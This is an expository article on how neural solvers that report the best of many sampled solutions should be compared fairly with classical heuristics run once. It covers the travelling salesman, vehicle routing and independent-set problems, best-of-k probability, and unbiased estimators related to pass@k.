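# Comparing neural solvers that sample many solutions with classical heuristics run once

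## Learned solvers, classical heuristics and the scores used to compare them

Combinatorial optimisation is the search for the best arrangement among a finite but enormous number of possible ones, such as the shortest round trip through a hundred cities. Many of these problems are NP-hard. No known method solves every case of them in reasonable time, and most researchers believe that none exists. Practitioners therefore rely on classical heuristics, which are hand-designed methods that find good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks for this task. These learned solvers train on many instances of a problem (concrete cases, such as particular sets of 100 cities) and then output solutions to new ones.

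Papers on learned solvers normally compare them with classical heuristics in a table of solution quality and running time. The learned solver has usually produced hundreds or thousands of candidate solutions for each instance, and the table shows only the best, while the heuristic has often run just once. Whether this comparison is fair depends on whether the two methods should be given the same number of attempts, the same computing time, the same energy, or only the same instances.

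### Three problems

In the travelling salesman problem, a solution is a tour that visits every city once and returns to the start, and the goal is to find the shortest one. The problem is NP-hard even when the cities are points on a flat map (Bello, Pham and colleagues, 2016, *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*). The usual test instance in this literature is 100 random points in a square of side 1, for which the shortest tour has an average length of about 7.76.

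Capacitated vehicle routing adds a depot and a fleet. Each customer has a demand, each route starts and ends at the depot, and the total demand on a route cannot exceed the vehicle's capacity. The objective is to visit each customer once and minimize the total distance. In the standard random instances with 100 customers, demands range from 1 to 9 and each vehicle holds 50, so a solution typically needs at least ten routes.

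A graph consists of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. An independent set is a set of nodes in which no two share an edge, and the maximum independent set problem is to find the largest one in a given graph. For example, if the nodes are people and the edges join those who have quarrelled, the solution is the largest group in which no two people have quarrelled. Higher scores are better for this problem, whereas lower scores are better for the routing problems.

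### How a learned solver produces one solution or many

Most learned solvers for routing build a solution one step at a time. The Attention Model, which Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, introduced, is the standard example. Its encoder runs once per instance and turns each city into a vector of 128 numbers that reflects where the city lies relative to the others. Its decoder then runs once per step. From the vectors of the first city, the latest city and the map as a whole, it computes a score for every city, sets the scores of visited cities to minus infinity, and converts the rest into probabilities. One city joins the tour and the decoder runs again. The probability of a whole tour $\pi$ for an instance $s$ is the product of the steps:

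$$p(\pi \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(\pi_t \mid s, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the network so that short tours become probable. Kool and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which needs no solved examples. The network draws a tour for a random instance, and the training procedure makes its choices more likely if the tour is shorter than one from an earlier copy of the network, and less likely if it is longer. For the travelling salesman problem, they trained the network for 100 rounds of 1.28 million random instances each.

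The trained network gives a probability distribution over tours, which can be decoded into tours in several ways. Greedy decoding takes the most probable city at every step, so it yields one tour per instance. Random sampling draws each city according to its probability, so each repetition can produce a different tour. A sampled tour tends to be longer than the greedy one, but one can sample many and keep the shortest. Kool and colleagues sampled 1,280 tours per instance, in under a second on a graphics processor. On instances with 100 cities, the mean tour length was 8.12 with greedy decoding and 7.94 with the best of the 1,280 samples.

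*POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to generate many different tours without randomness. A tour is a loop, so it can start at any city. POMO, which uses the Attention Model's architecture but a different training method, builds a greedy tour from each of the 100 cities in turn. These tours differ because the network is imperfect, and the best of the 100 is noticeably shorter than a typical one. POMO also uses symmetry augmentation, which flips or rotates the map. This leaves the best tour unchanged but gives the network different coordinates, which often lead to a different answer. A square has eight such symmetries (counting the one that does nothing), so 100 starts on each of 8 maps give 800 tours, called trajectories in the literature. A single POMO tour averaged 7.84 in length, the best of 100 averaged 7.80 and the best of 800 averaged 7.77.

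These counts have become customary. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026) cites 1,280 for the Attention Model and 800 for POMO as examples of the convention, which gives every instance the same number regardless of difficulty. The general recipe uses N starts for each of K transformed copies, "without any stochastic sampling" (*UCPO*, 2025). It can be applied to other problems, but less effectively. In vehicle routing, for instance, only a few customers can come first in an optimal solution, but Kwon and colleagues started from every customer anyway.

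Learned solvers for independent sets are more varied. Some add one node at a time, much like the Attention Model, while others return the whole set at once, using the diffusion technique also found in image generators. Both types can be run repeatedly. *Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) tested solvers of both types and took the best of 20 outputs from each.

Here, a sample is any complete candidate solution from a learned solver, whether it came from a random draw or from a particular start and rotation. Best-of-N means producing N samples for an instance and keeping the one with the best objective value. An attempt is one complete solution from either a learned solver or a heuristic, so a single heuristic run is also an attempt. Solution quality depends on how samples are produced as well as how many there are. Kwon and colleagues applied the eight map symmetries to the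 Attention Model and found that, on 100 cities, the best of 8 greedy tours was shorter (7.89) than the best of 1,280 random ones (7.92). On vehicle routing with 50 customers, the best of the random samples was shorter (10.59 against 10.67).

### Classical heuristics, from simple rules to full solvers

The weakest classical methods are construction rules. DIMACS's *Results Page*, from a public contest between travelling salesman programs, defines them as algorithms that put a tour together from smaller parts and "stop as soon as one has been constructed". The nearest neighbour rule goes from the current city to the closest unvisited one until none is left, then returns to the start from wherever it ended up. Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis (1977), in *An Analysis of Several Heuristics for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that in the worst case the ratio of its tour length to the shortest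 possible grows with the logarithm of the number of cities. Farthest insertion keeps a closed tour and repeatedly adds the city farthest from it, wherever the detour is smallest. Inserting city $i$ between neighbours $j$ and $k$ adds a detour of $d_{ji} + d_{ik} - d_{jk}$. The choice of rule matters a good deal, even though each fits in a few lines of code. In the tests by Kool and colleagues on 100 random cities, the average tour length was 9.68 for nearest neighbour and 8.35 for farthest insertion.

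For independent sets, the corresponding rule is degree-based greedy, which repeatedly adds the node with the fewest remaining neighbours to the set, then deletes that node and its neighbours from the graph. Wu and colleagues say that most papers on neural and related methods leave out this baseline.

Local search starts from a finished solution and makes small changes, keeping each one that improves the objective. The classic move for tours is 2-opt, which removes two edges and reconnects the two pieces the other way round to remove a crossing. The search ends when no such move shortens the tour. 2-opt belongs to the k-opt family, whose moves exchange k edges at a time. *General k-opt submoves for the Lin–Kernighan TSP heuristic* (Helsgaun, 2009) describes k-opt as the most widely used heuristic for the problem. Bae ran the Attention Model on a workload in which half the instances had clustered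 cities, unlike its training data, and the best of 100 samples was on average 28% longer than the reference tour. A 2-opt pass, taking about 3 milliseconds per tour, reduced that gap to 2.5%. For independent sets, the comparable move takes one node out and puts two in.

Full solvers use local search within a larger strategy for escaping dead ends. LKH (Lin-Kernighan-Helsgaun) exchanges up to five edges at a time but considers only a short list of promising edges at each city. An entry in the DIMACS archive reports that LKH found the optimal tour for every instance with a known optimum that its developer could obtain, the largest with 13,509 cities. Ammann, Ostermann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Speed-Up for Helsgaun's TSP Heuristic by Relaxing the Positive Gain Criterion* that optimal tours are common at a few hundred cities. The later version LKH-3 also handles vehicle routing.

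Hybrid genetic search (HGS) is a leading heuristic for vehicle routing. *Hybrid Genetic Search for the CVRP* (Vidal, 2020) presents an open-source version that keeps a population of solutions, combines two of them into a new one, improves it by local search, and adds it to the population. During the search, it allows overloaded vehicles at a penalty, because good solutions tend to lie close to the capacity limit. On 100 benchmark instances with 100 to 1,000 customers, given 4 to 40 minutes each on one processor thread, its routes were on average 0.11% longer than the best known.

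*Finding Near-Optimal Independent Sets at Scale* (Lamm, Sanders and colleagues, 2015) introduced ReduMIS, a variant of KaMIS, the strong solver for independent sets. ReduMIS first shrinks the graph with rules that still allow a largest independent set to be found. For example, a node with only one neighbour always belongs to some largest independent set, so the program can accept the node and delete the neighbour. It then runs an evolutionary search with local search on the remaining graph. When the search stalls, ReduMIS accepts the tenth of the nodes in its best set that have the fewest neighbours, shrinks the graph again, and repeats the process until no nodes are left or time runs out.

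Whether a second run or a longer run can help varies from method to method:

| Method | Can a repeated run give a different solution? | Does more time help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, farthest insertion | Only from a different starting city | No, the rule stops at one tour |
| Degree-based greedy | Only through ties between nodes | No, the rule stops at one set |
| 2-opt | Only from a different starting tour or order of moves | Only until no move improves the tour |
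| LKH | Yes, with a new random seed | Yes, through more trials |
| HGS | Yes, with a new random seed | Yes, it restarts until the time limit |
| KaMIS | Yes, with a new random seed | Yes, up to the time limit |

A deterministic solver can still give different solutions to the same problem. Google's OR-Tools, a routing package often used in practice, always returns the same answer for the same file, but that answer depends on the order in which the file lists the customers. Vidal shuffled this order to get ten different runs, and averaged over ten seeds for the randomised solvers.

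### The optimality gap

Tour lengths depend on the instance, so papers usually report the optimality gap, the percentage by which a solution is worse than the optimal or best-known one. For a routing problem with solution value $z$ and reference value $z^*$,

$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{z - z^*}{z^*}$$

If the best tour is 800 km long and a solver returns one of 820 km, the gap is 2.5%. For independent sets, the sign in the numerator flips, so finding 48 nodes where 50 are possible is a gap of 4%. Papers normally report the average gap over a test set, often of 10,000 random instances. The POMO lengths above correspond to gaps of 1.07% for a single tour, 0.46% for the best of 100 and 0.14% for the best of 800.

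The usefulness of a gap depends on the quality of its reference solution. For 100 cities, the reference is the true optimum, because the exact solver Concorde can prove it. Exact methods of this type can solve instances with several tens of thousands of cities. Vehicle routing is harder, and no algorithm could solve 10,000 random instances to optimality in reasonable time, so Kwon and colleagues used the solutions of LKH-3 as the reference. LKH-3 therefore has a gap of zero by definition, and a better method has a negative gap. L2I, a learned solver in their table, averaged 15.57 on 100 customers against 15.68 for LKH-3, a gap of about −0.7%. Vidal instead used the best-known values from a public library of benchmark instances, and Kool and colleagues used the best value among all the methods in their table. On a variant of vehicle routing where several vehicles may share one delivery, the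 Attention Model had the best value, so its 0.00% gap means only that the other learned solver in those rows did worse.

### One row above another

Suppose a paper reports the following result. The numbers are invented, the form is typical.

| Method | Mean gap, 100 customers |
|---|---|
| Neural, best of 1,280 | 1.0% |
| Heuristic, one run | 1.5% |

Both sides were given the same instances and objective, but nominally different numbers of attempts, 1,280 for the neural solver and one for the heuristic. The amount of work in one run varies widely between heuristics. A construction rule makes a single pass and produces a single solution, whereas one run of LKH-3, as Kool and colleagues used it on vehicle routing, allowed up to 10,000 internal trials. LKH-3 took 13 hours on the 10,000 test instances with 100 customers, while the Attention Model took 2 hours with 1,280 samples. These times are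 also hard to compare, because the network ran on a graphics processor and the heuristic on 32 virtual processor cores, and Kool and colleagues warn that programming language and hardware can change running times by two orders of magnitude. Neither time includes training, which for POMO on 100 cities took about a week when left to converge fully.

Kwon and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they compared POMO with the Attention Model using greedy decoding. POMO picks the best of many tours even without the rotated maps, which they judged gave it "an unfair advantage", so they added a row in which POMO builds one tour from one random start. That row can also be used to compare POMO with a classical heuristic. Setting one POMO tour (1.07%) against one farthest-insertion tour (7.59%) compares two ways of building a tour, whereas using the best of 800 POMO tours would mix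 how well the network builds a tour with the benefit of 800 attempts.

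## How taking the best of N samples changes a score

A solver that draws many samples and keeps the best one gets a better score than the same solver run once. Part of its lead over a heuristic run once can therefore come from the number of attempts alone. We can use elementary probability to calculate how large that part can be, and the calculation is simplest when the two solvers are equally good.

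### Two equally good solvers

Suppose that solvers A and B have the same distribution of tour lengths on some instance. A draws N tours and B draws M, all independently, and each keeps its shortest. If lengths vary continuously, exact ties have probability zero, so exactly one of the N + M tours is the shortest. All of them come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be that tour. A drew N of them, and therefore

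$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{N}{N+M}.$$

If the two solvers are equally skilled and A takes 8 samples against a single run, A wins with probability 8/9, or 89%. With 1,280 samples the probability is 1280/1281, so A would lose on about eight instances in a test set of 10,000. If N and M are equal, the probability is one half.

This argument holds whatever the shape or width of the distribution. If all the tour lengths were the same to four decimal places, A would still win 99.92% of the instances with its 1,280 samples, though a table of mean gaps would show a tie. The count of instances won therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts and doesn't measure the margin.

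Independent sets can tie because their sizes are whole numbers. The formula then holds only if each tie is broken by picking one of the tied solutions at random, and outright wins are rarer than the formula gives. On an easy graph, where both solvers find a largest set every time, extra attempts don't help.

### The best-of-k curve

Most tables report mean gaps, so the average size of the improvement usually matters more than the number of wins. The best-of-k curve gives this average. If $X_1, \dots, X_k$ are the costs (tour lengths or gaps) of k independent samples for one instance, the curve is the expected value of the smallest:

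$$f(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min(X_1, \dots, X_k)\right].$$

At k = 1, the expected best result is the solver's average result from a single sample. The curve for a test set is the average of its instances' curves. For independent sets, where larger is better, the maximum replaces the minimum and the curve rises with k.

The curve has diminishing returns. One more sample helps only if it beats all k earlier ones, and by the symmetry argument above it does so with probability 1/(k+1). It then improves the result by the distance between the two smallest costs among the k+1. If $X_{(1)}$ and $X_{(2)}$ are those two costs,

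$$f(k) - f(k+1) = \frac{1}{k+1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[X_{(2)} - X_{(1)}\right].$$

The second sample beats the first half the time, while the 101st beats all the earlier ones about 1% of the time. The improvements also usually get smaller, because the best costs lie closer together in a larger sample. Whatever the distribution, each additional sample improves the best cost by no more, on average, than the one before it. Bae used stored tours to compute curves of best cost against number of samples for 840 instances of the travelling salesman problem, and all of them flattened in this way. In the POMO results, going from one tour to 100 reduced the gap by 0.61 percentage points, and the next 700 tours reduced it by only 0.32.

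### Why spread matters as well as the mean

A solver that always returns the same tour gains nothing from repetition. If its results vary, the best of many can be far better than the average, and the benefit grows with the variation. The normal distribution makes this easy to calculate. If the gaps on an instance are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

$$f(k) = \mu - \sigma e_k,$$

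where $e_k$ is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (The distribution is symmetric, so the smallest draw lies equally far below zero on average.)

No exact formula gives $e_k$ for every k, as the essayist Gwern notes, but a computer can evaluate it from an integral that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, sets out. With φ for the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ for its cumulative probability, the integral is

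$$e_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx.$$

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator. The expected best of k normally distributed scores is about $(0.2069\ln\ln k + 0.942)^4$ standard deviations below the mean, and this is accurate for k from 2 to 100 million. The formula gives about 2.50 for k = 100, where the exact value is 2.51, and about 3.31 for k = 1,280. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,280 therefore lowers the expected best by only 0.8 standard deviations.

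Consider a learned solver whose samples have a mean gap of 6% and a standard deviation of 1% on an instance. One competitor is a deterministic heuristic with a gap of 4%. Another is a randomised heuristic, also with a mean of 4%, whose runs have a standard deviation of 0.5%. These numbers are invented. The expected best gaps are as follows:

| Attempts | Learned solver | Deterministic heuristic | Randomised heuristic |
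|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00% | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| 4 | 4.97% | 4.00% | 3.49% |
| 25 | 4.03% | 4.00% | 3.02% |
| 30 | 3.96% | 4.00% | 2.98% |
| 100 | 3.49% | 4.00% | 2.75% |
| 1,280 | 2.69% | 4.00% | 2.34% |

The learned solver is clearly worse than the deterministic heuristic when each gets one attempt. It matches the heuristic at 27 or 28 samples, and at 100 it is half a percentage point better. Its individual tours don't improve with more samples. Only 2.3% of them beat the heuristic, but the chance that at least one of 100 does so is 90%.

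A table comparing the learned solver's best of 100 samples with a single run of the randomised heuristic would show the learned solver winning, and would flatter it just as much, since a single run also averages 4%. When both get 100 attempts, the heuristic is ahead by about 0.75 points. The heuristic needs only four runs to match the learned solver's best of 100, while the learned solver needs just over 1,000 samples to match the heuristic's best of 100.

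The learned solver's one advantage is that its results vary twice as much, so each increase in $e_k$ lowers its expected best twice as far. If the normal model still held at that point, the curves would meet at roughly 18,000 attempts each, where both solvers reach 2%, and the learned solver would lead from there on. Curves also cross in real experiments. Chiarandini, Paquete and colleagues, in *Experiments on Metaheuristics*, compare two search methods for colouring graphs and point out that a user might prefer the one with the worse average because its results are more predictable. That makes sense for a user who runs the method once, but the less predictable method may be better for someone who can run it a thousand times and keep the best result.

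Training can also trade a better single-sample score for a better best-of-N score. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives an example in which a learner chooses the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. The reward for a draw x is x² if x lies between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. With one draw, the best centre is well below 1, because a draw above 1 earns nothing. With many draws, the best centre is closer to 1, because only one of them has to land just below 1.

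They found a similar trade-off when training language models on mathematics problems. A Llama model trained to succeed on a single attempt solved 51.2% of the test problems in one attempt and 56.8% in 16. The same model trained to succeed at least once in eight attempts solved 48.6% in one and 61.9% in 16. For routing, this means that a network trained for a good best-of-N result may produce worse individual tours than one trained to produce a single good tour, and a comparison based on one tour each would understate how well it performs with N samples.

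### Where the normal model fails

A gap measured from a true optimum cannot be negative, but a normal distribution has no lower limit. This hardly affects the example, because zero is six standard deviations below the learned solver's mean, but it matters a great deal for stronger solvers. With a mean gap of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.5%, the formula puts the expected best gap from 100 samples at −0.25%, which is impossible. POMO's single tours have an average gap of about 1%, so the formula is of little use for a solver of that quality.

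Real results also tend to have a different shape. Chiarandini and colleagues write that the costs of search heuristics do not seem to follow a normal distribution, and they cite work in which a Weibull distribution fitted well. A Weibull distribution can have a lower limit $a$. The probability that a cost exceeds $x$ is then

$$P(X > x) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{x-a}{s}\right)^c\right],$$

where $s$ sets the width and $c$ the shape. The smallest of k independent costs exceeds $x$ only if all k do, so this probability must be raised to the power k. The result is another Weibull distribution with the same lower limit, but narrower by a factor of $k^{1/c}$. The best-of-k curve is therefore

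$$f(k) = a + b\,k^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 1/c,$$

where $b$ is the average distance of a single sample from the limit.

Bae fitted a curve of this form to pools of 1,000 sampled tours per instance. The median R² (the share of variation that the curve accounts for) was between 0.996 and 0.999. This close fit makes the power law a better guide than the normal model near the optimum, but it does not prove that the underlying costs are Weibull or that the curve continues in the same way to a million samples. The exponent α determines how many more samples it takes to get closer to the limit. If α is 0.5, halving the distance takes four times as many samples.

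### Samples that resemble one another

The spread in these formulas is the spread among samples for a single instance. A standard deviation calculated over a whole test set is larger, because it includes the differences between easy and hard instances. Drawing more samples cannot turn a hard instance into an easy one. If a share ρ of the total variance is common to all samples for an instance, only the rest contributes to the benefit. In the normal model, the average curve becomes

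$$f(k) = \mu - \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_k.$$

If the 1% standard deviation in the example were measured across the whole test set, and half of the variance came from differences between instances, the learned solver's best of 100 samples would average 4.23% instead of 3.49%. It would need about 260 samples instead of 28 to match a heuristic fixed at 4%.

The same formula applies to samples whose correlation is ρ for some other reason. For instance, if all the tours in a batch share their first 50 cities, a poor choice in that half lengthens them all. The tours still vary, but less than the same number of independent tours would.

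Exact copies of a sample do not improve the best score. If 100 samples are 20 independent tours repeated five times each, they count as only 20 samples. The expected best in the example is then 4.13%, which is still worse than the deterministic heuristic's result. Similarly, a solver whose 1,280 samples amount to 20 independent ones beats a single sample from an equally good solver with probability 20/21 (95%), not 1280/1281. Deterministic decoding is especially prone to producing copies. A network that had learned to solve an instance perfectly would return the same closed tour from each of POMO's 100 starting cities, so the 100 attempts would count as one sample.

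Random sampling can also repeat a tour, and does so more often when the network puts most of its probability on a few tours. These repeats need no separate correction, because the draws are still independent and the distribution that determines f(k) already gives common tours more weight.

### Calculating the curve from stored samples

A published best-of-1,280 result is a single point on the curve, but a researcher who has kept the cost of every sample can calculate the rest. Let $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(m)}$ be the m stored costs for an instance in increasing order. One way to estimate f(k) is to pick k of them at random, record the smallest, and average over many repetitions. This leaves some random noise in the curve, which becomes a source of bias if someone then optimises the sample budget on it. Bae instead uses the exact average over all possible subsets of size k:

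$$\hat f(k) = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{m-k+1} x_{(j)}\,\binom{m-j}{k-1}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k costs from m. The coefficient of $x_{(j)}$ is the number of those choices in which $x_{(j)}$ is the smallest cost, which means the other k−1 costs come from the m−j costs after it in the order.

Take the costs 10, 11, 13 and 16, with k = 2. There are six possible pairs. The smaller cost is 10 in three of them, 11 in two, and 13 in one. The estimate is

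$$\hat f(2) = \frac{3\times 10 + 2\times 11 + 1\times 13}{6} = \frac{65}{6} \approx 10.83.$$

The cost of 16 has no weight because it is never the better of two. The same four costs give 12.5 for k = 1, 10.25 for k = 3 and 10 for k = 4, so the second, third and fourth samples lower the score by 1.67, 0.58 and 0.25.

If the stored costs are independent draws, this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average. Any k of the stored costs are also independent draws, so the smallest of them has the right expected value, and the average over all subsets of size k has the same expected value. Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic.

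The binomial coefficients can become enormous. The number of ways to choose 640 samples from 1,280 has 384 digits, too many for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Walder and Karkhanis avoid the problem by cancelling common factors. For costs, this means starting with a weight of k/m on the smallest and finding each later weight from the one before:

$$w_1 = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad w_{j+1} = w_j\,\frac{m-j-k+1}{m-j}.$$

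In the example this gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, as before.

### The same formula for language models

Researchers who test language models on programming or mathematics use a close relative of this estimator, called pass@k. It is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of the m stored answers are correct, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

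The fraction is the share of subsets that contain no correct answer. If a correct answer has cost 0 and a wrong one has cost 1, the best-of-k cost equals this fraction, so pass@k is 1 minus the best-of-k cost. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the estimators for both kinds of score and notes that they coincide when scores are binary. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), a paper on training language models to simplify mathematical proofs, derives the estimator for a maximum and gets the one for a minimum by negating the values.

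The binary version is also useful in optimisation, where any tour no longer than a chosen length can count as a success. In the example above, two of the four tours have a length of 11 or less. The chance that a random pair contains at least one of them is 1 − 1/6, or 5/6. If the threshold is the optimal length, the same calculation gives the chance of finding an optimal tour in k samples.

### Bias and noise in the estimate

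An older way to use stored results is to draw the k costs with replacement, so the same stored cost can appear more than once. *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms* recommended this for algorithms that people run several times, noting that it uses the data more fully than performing m separate batches of k runs and averaging the best result from each. It also gives estimates for other values of k from the same runs.

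Drawing with replacement, however, makes repeated attempts look less useful than they are, since a second draw may return the first cost again. For the costs 10, 11, 13 and 16, the expected best of two draws is 11.25 with replacement and 10.83 without. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this bias is always pessimistic unless the results do not vary or only one is drawn. The paper studied the tuning of text classifiers, where researchers train a model with many settings and report the best result.

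Tang and colleagues also tested the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate a margin of error by resampling the data. They simulated studies with 50 stored results each. The 95% intervals for the expected best of 20 contained the true value in only about 70% of cases. The bootstrap can only reuse results already in the data, and the data rarely include the extreme results that an expected best depends on.

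Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared the exact estimator, which is unbiased, with two biased ones and found that the exact estimator varied most from one study to another. They took 100 tuning runs for each of two text classifiers, one clearly better than the other, and repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 runs for each. When they estimated the best of all the runs drawn, the exact estimator ranked the weaker classifier first more often than either biased estimator did. They recommend drawing with replacement for this reason.

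Their advice applies less strongly to learned solvers, because Dodge and colleagues compared two single curves, whereas a routing benchmark averages thousands. In the normal model, the best of 100 samples for one instance has a standard deviation of about 0.43σ. Averaging over 10,000 instances divides this by 100, making it negligible, but does not remove a bias that affects every instance in the same direction. The exact estimator is therefore better for large test sets. With only a few instances, the noise matters, and it is worst when k equals m, because the estimate then depends on one stored cost per instance. Storing several times as many samples as the largest k of interest reduces this noise.

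The estimator works only up to k = m, the number of stored samples. Walder and Karkhanis proved that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists for larger k. A researcher with 100 stored tours per instance cannot calculate the expected best of 1,280 without assuming something about the shape of the curve, such as the power law above.

### A fixed pool is different

All of this assumes that a solver can keep drawing new samples. POMO's usual procedure cannot, because it produces the same 800 tours each time it runs on the same instance. The length of the best tour is therefore fixed, with no sampling error.

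The pool can still be used to calculate how good the best of 100 tours would be on average if the 100 were selected at random. Bae points out that the exact formula then gives the true curve, not an estimate, because the 800 tours are the whole population. Drawing with replacement would describe a different procedure, because 800 such draws would include the pool's best tour only 63% of the time, while the actual procedure always includes it. The 100 starts on a single map that Kwon and colleagues reported might be better or worse than a random 100. Since the tours in the pool are neither random nor independent, POMO's chance of beating an equally good solver's single run is not simply 800/801.

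The best of N independent random samples can be much worse than the best of N greedy tours from different starting cities, even with the same kind of network. Bae sampled POMO tours at random on 50 ordinary 100-city instances, and the best of 100 had an average gap of 9.19%. Kwon and colleagues had reported a gap of 0.46% for the best of 100 greedy tours, on a different test set.

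## The view that the best of N samples is the solver's proper result

Extra samples improve a solver's score even when the solver is no better than its rival. On one view, this needs no correction, because a learned solver is a program that draws N solutions and returns the best one. Its score should be the quality of that solution, and the heuristic's score should be the quality of whatever it returns in normal use. On this view, the two methods only have to be tested on the same instances.

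### Why the best sample might be the right one to report

The main argument is that a user needs only the best solution. If a program samples 1,280 routes, a dispatcher who needs one for tomorrow's van has no reason to care about the 1,279 worse ones. The program can identify the shortest tour it sampled without knowing the length of the optimal tour, because measuring a tour of 100 cities only requires adding up 100 distances. Bello and colleagues argued in 2016 that because evaluating a tour takes little computation, a learned solver can consider many candidates and select the best, much as classical solvers do.

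Choosing the best of N samples requires a way to compare them. A language model that answers a mathematics problem 100 times may be right once, but a user who can't check the answers won't know which one to keep. In optimisation, the user can compare solutions by their objective values, provided these can be calculated before carrying out the plan. Kool and colleagues included a problem where they can't be, because a salesman collecting prizes learns the size of each one only on arrival. The salesman can't travel 1,280 routes and then choose the best, and for this problem their table has a greedy row but no sampling row. With 100 nodes, the greedy result was 2.7% worse than that of a classical search that replanned during the trip.

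The second argument is that extra samples can take little extra time, because they are independent and a graphics processor can compute many at once. In Bello and colleagues' tests on 100 cities, 128 samples and 1,280 samples both took 10.3 seconds per instance, so stopping at 128 would have saved no time. Once the processor is full, however, more samples take longer. Drawing 12,800 took 31 seconds, and 1.28 million took 44 minutes.

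Classical solvers also examine many candidates in a single reported run. LKH-3, for example, can make thousands of internal trials, and few people would insist on stopping it after the first. Sampling is the only search a network like the Attention Model does, so on this view, limiting it to one sample would remove part of the method.

Sampling also cannot make up for a solver that has learned nothing. Bello and colleagues tested this on the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. With 200 items, their learned solver reached the optimal value of 57.45. Random search, which considered as many valid selections, reached 35.95, far below the 55.42 of a simple rule that ranks items by their ratio of weight to value. Kool and colleagues remark that even a random policy performs well with many samples, but 1,280 samples are far too few for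 100 cities. Two random points in a unit square are about 0.52 apart on average, so a random tour is about 52 long. The best of 1,280 such tours would be around 45 long, compared with 7.94 for the Attention Model.

These arguments are good reasons to report the best-of-N score, but much weaker reasons to run the heuristic only once. If the heuristic is randomised, its user can also run it many times, measure each result and keep the best. An equally good heuristic run once would lose to the best of 1,280 samples on almost every instance. The point about internal search applies to LKH-3 but not to farthest insertion.

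### How two early papers set up their tables

Bello and colleagues used 1,000 random instances for each problem size. On 100 cities, their network's greedy tours averaged 8.30 in length, and the best of 1.28 million samples averaged 7.88. They also trained 16 networks, took one greedy tour from each and kept the shortest, which averaged 7.97. The main classical competitor, the local search in OR-Tools, averaged 7.99. Optimal tours averaged 7.77.

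These results took very different amounts of computation. OR-Tools started from a tour built by a simple classical method, improved it until no small change helped, and stopped after about 0.10 seconds on an ordinary processor. The 16 networks took 0.15 seconds on a Tesla K80 graphics processor, which is fairly close to OR-Tools' time. The 1.28 million samples took 44 minutes per instance on the same card. Concorde, the exact solver, needed 0.22 seconds to find the optimal tour.

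An appendix to the paper lets OR-Tools search for longer. In guided local search, the program penalises features of the tour on which it is stuck, such as particular edges, so that it moves on to other tours. The average lengths on 100 cities, with the time per instance, were:

| Solutions considered | Network, random sampling | OR-Tools, guided local search |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8.05 (10.3 s) | 7.94 (1.4 s) |
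| 1,280 | 8.00 (10.3 s) | 7.84 (18.4 s) |
| 12,800 | 7.95 (31 s) | 7.77 (182 s) |
| 128,000 | 7.92 (265 s) | 7.77 (1,740 s) |
| 1,280,000 | 7.89 (2,640 s) | 7.77 (16,150 s) |

Guided local search did better at every solution count, and its result after 1,280 solutions was better than the network's after 1.28 million. The network's 7.88 in the main table comes from a tuned sampling temperature, which controls how varied the network's choices are. Bello and colleagues acknowledge that their method was much less competitive than guided local search, though it beat simulated annealing, another classical search. Classical search does consider many candidates too, but its row in the main table came from a version that stopped early.

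A "solution considered" also means something different in each column. Guided local search modifies its current tour and uses information about where it got stuck, while each random sample starts from scratch. Bello and colleagues tried to remove this difference with Active Search, which continues to train the network on the instance it is solving. Active Search reached a tour length of 7.83 after 1.28 million samples, which took 200 minutes.

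Kool and colleagues grouped the methods in their table by type. They compared greedy decoding with methods that construct a single solution, and the best of 1,280 samples with methods that consider several solutions through sampling or local search. They listed exact solvers and LKH-3 at the top as the best possible results. The network ran on a single 1080Ti card, while the classical programs could solve 32 instances at once.

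On 100 cities, greedy decoding (average length 8.12) took 6 seconds for all 10,000 instances, and farthest insertion (8.35) took 7. Each built one tour per instance in similar time, so this is about as even as such a comparison gets. In the other group, the best of 1,280 samples (7.94) took an hour and was slightly better than OR-Tools (7.99). Concorde solved all 10,000 instances to optimality in 3 minutes, but Kool and colleagues say they wanted to show that one method could learn good heuristics for several routing problems, not to beat Concorde.

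The grouping improves on a table that mixes everything together, but "several" covers a wide range. The OR-Tools figure that Kool and colleagues took from Bello and colleagues comes from the local search that stopped early. In the appendix to Bello and colleagues' paper, guided local search reaches a length of 7.84 after 1,280 solutions. This would have beaten the Attention Model's 7.94, though it took 18 seconds per instance, compared with less than one for the Attention Model. The two papers used different random instances, but their optimal lengths differ by only 0.01.

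Kool and colleagues were more careful about sample counts when they discussed an earlier learned solver for vehicle routing. That solver used beam search, keeping ten partial solutions at a time. They said they could not directly compare their 1,280 samples with it, but noted that their greedy solutions were already better on the larger instances.

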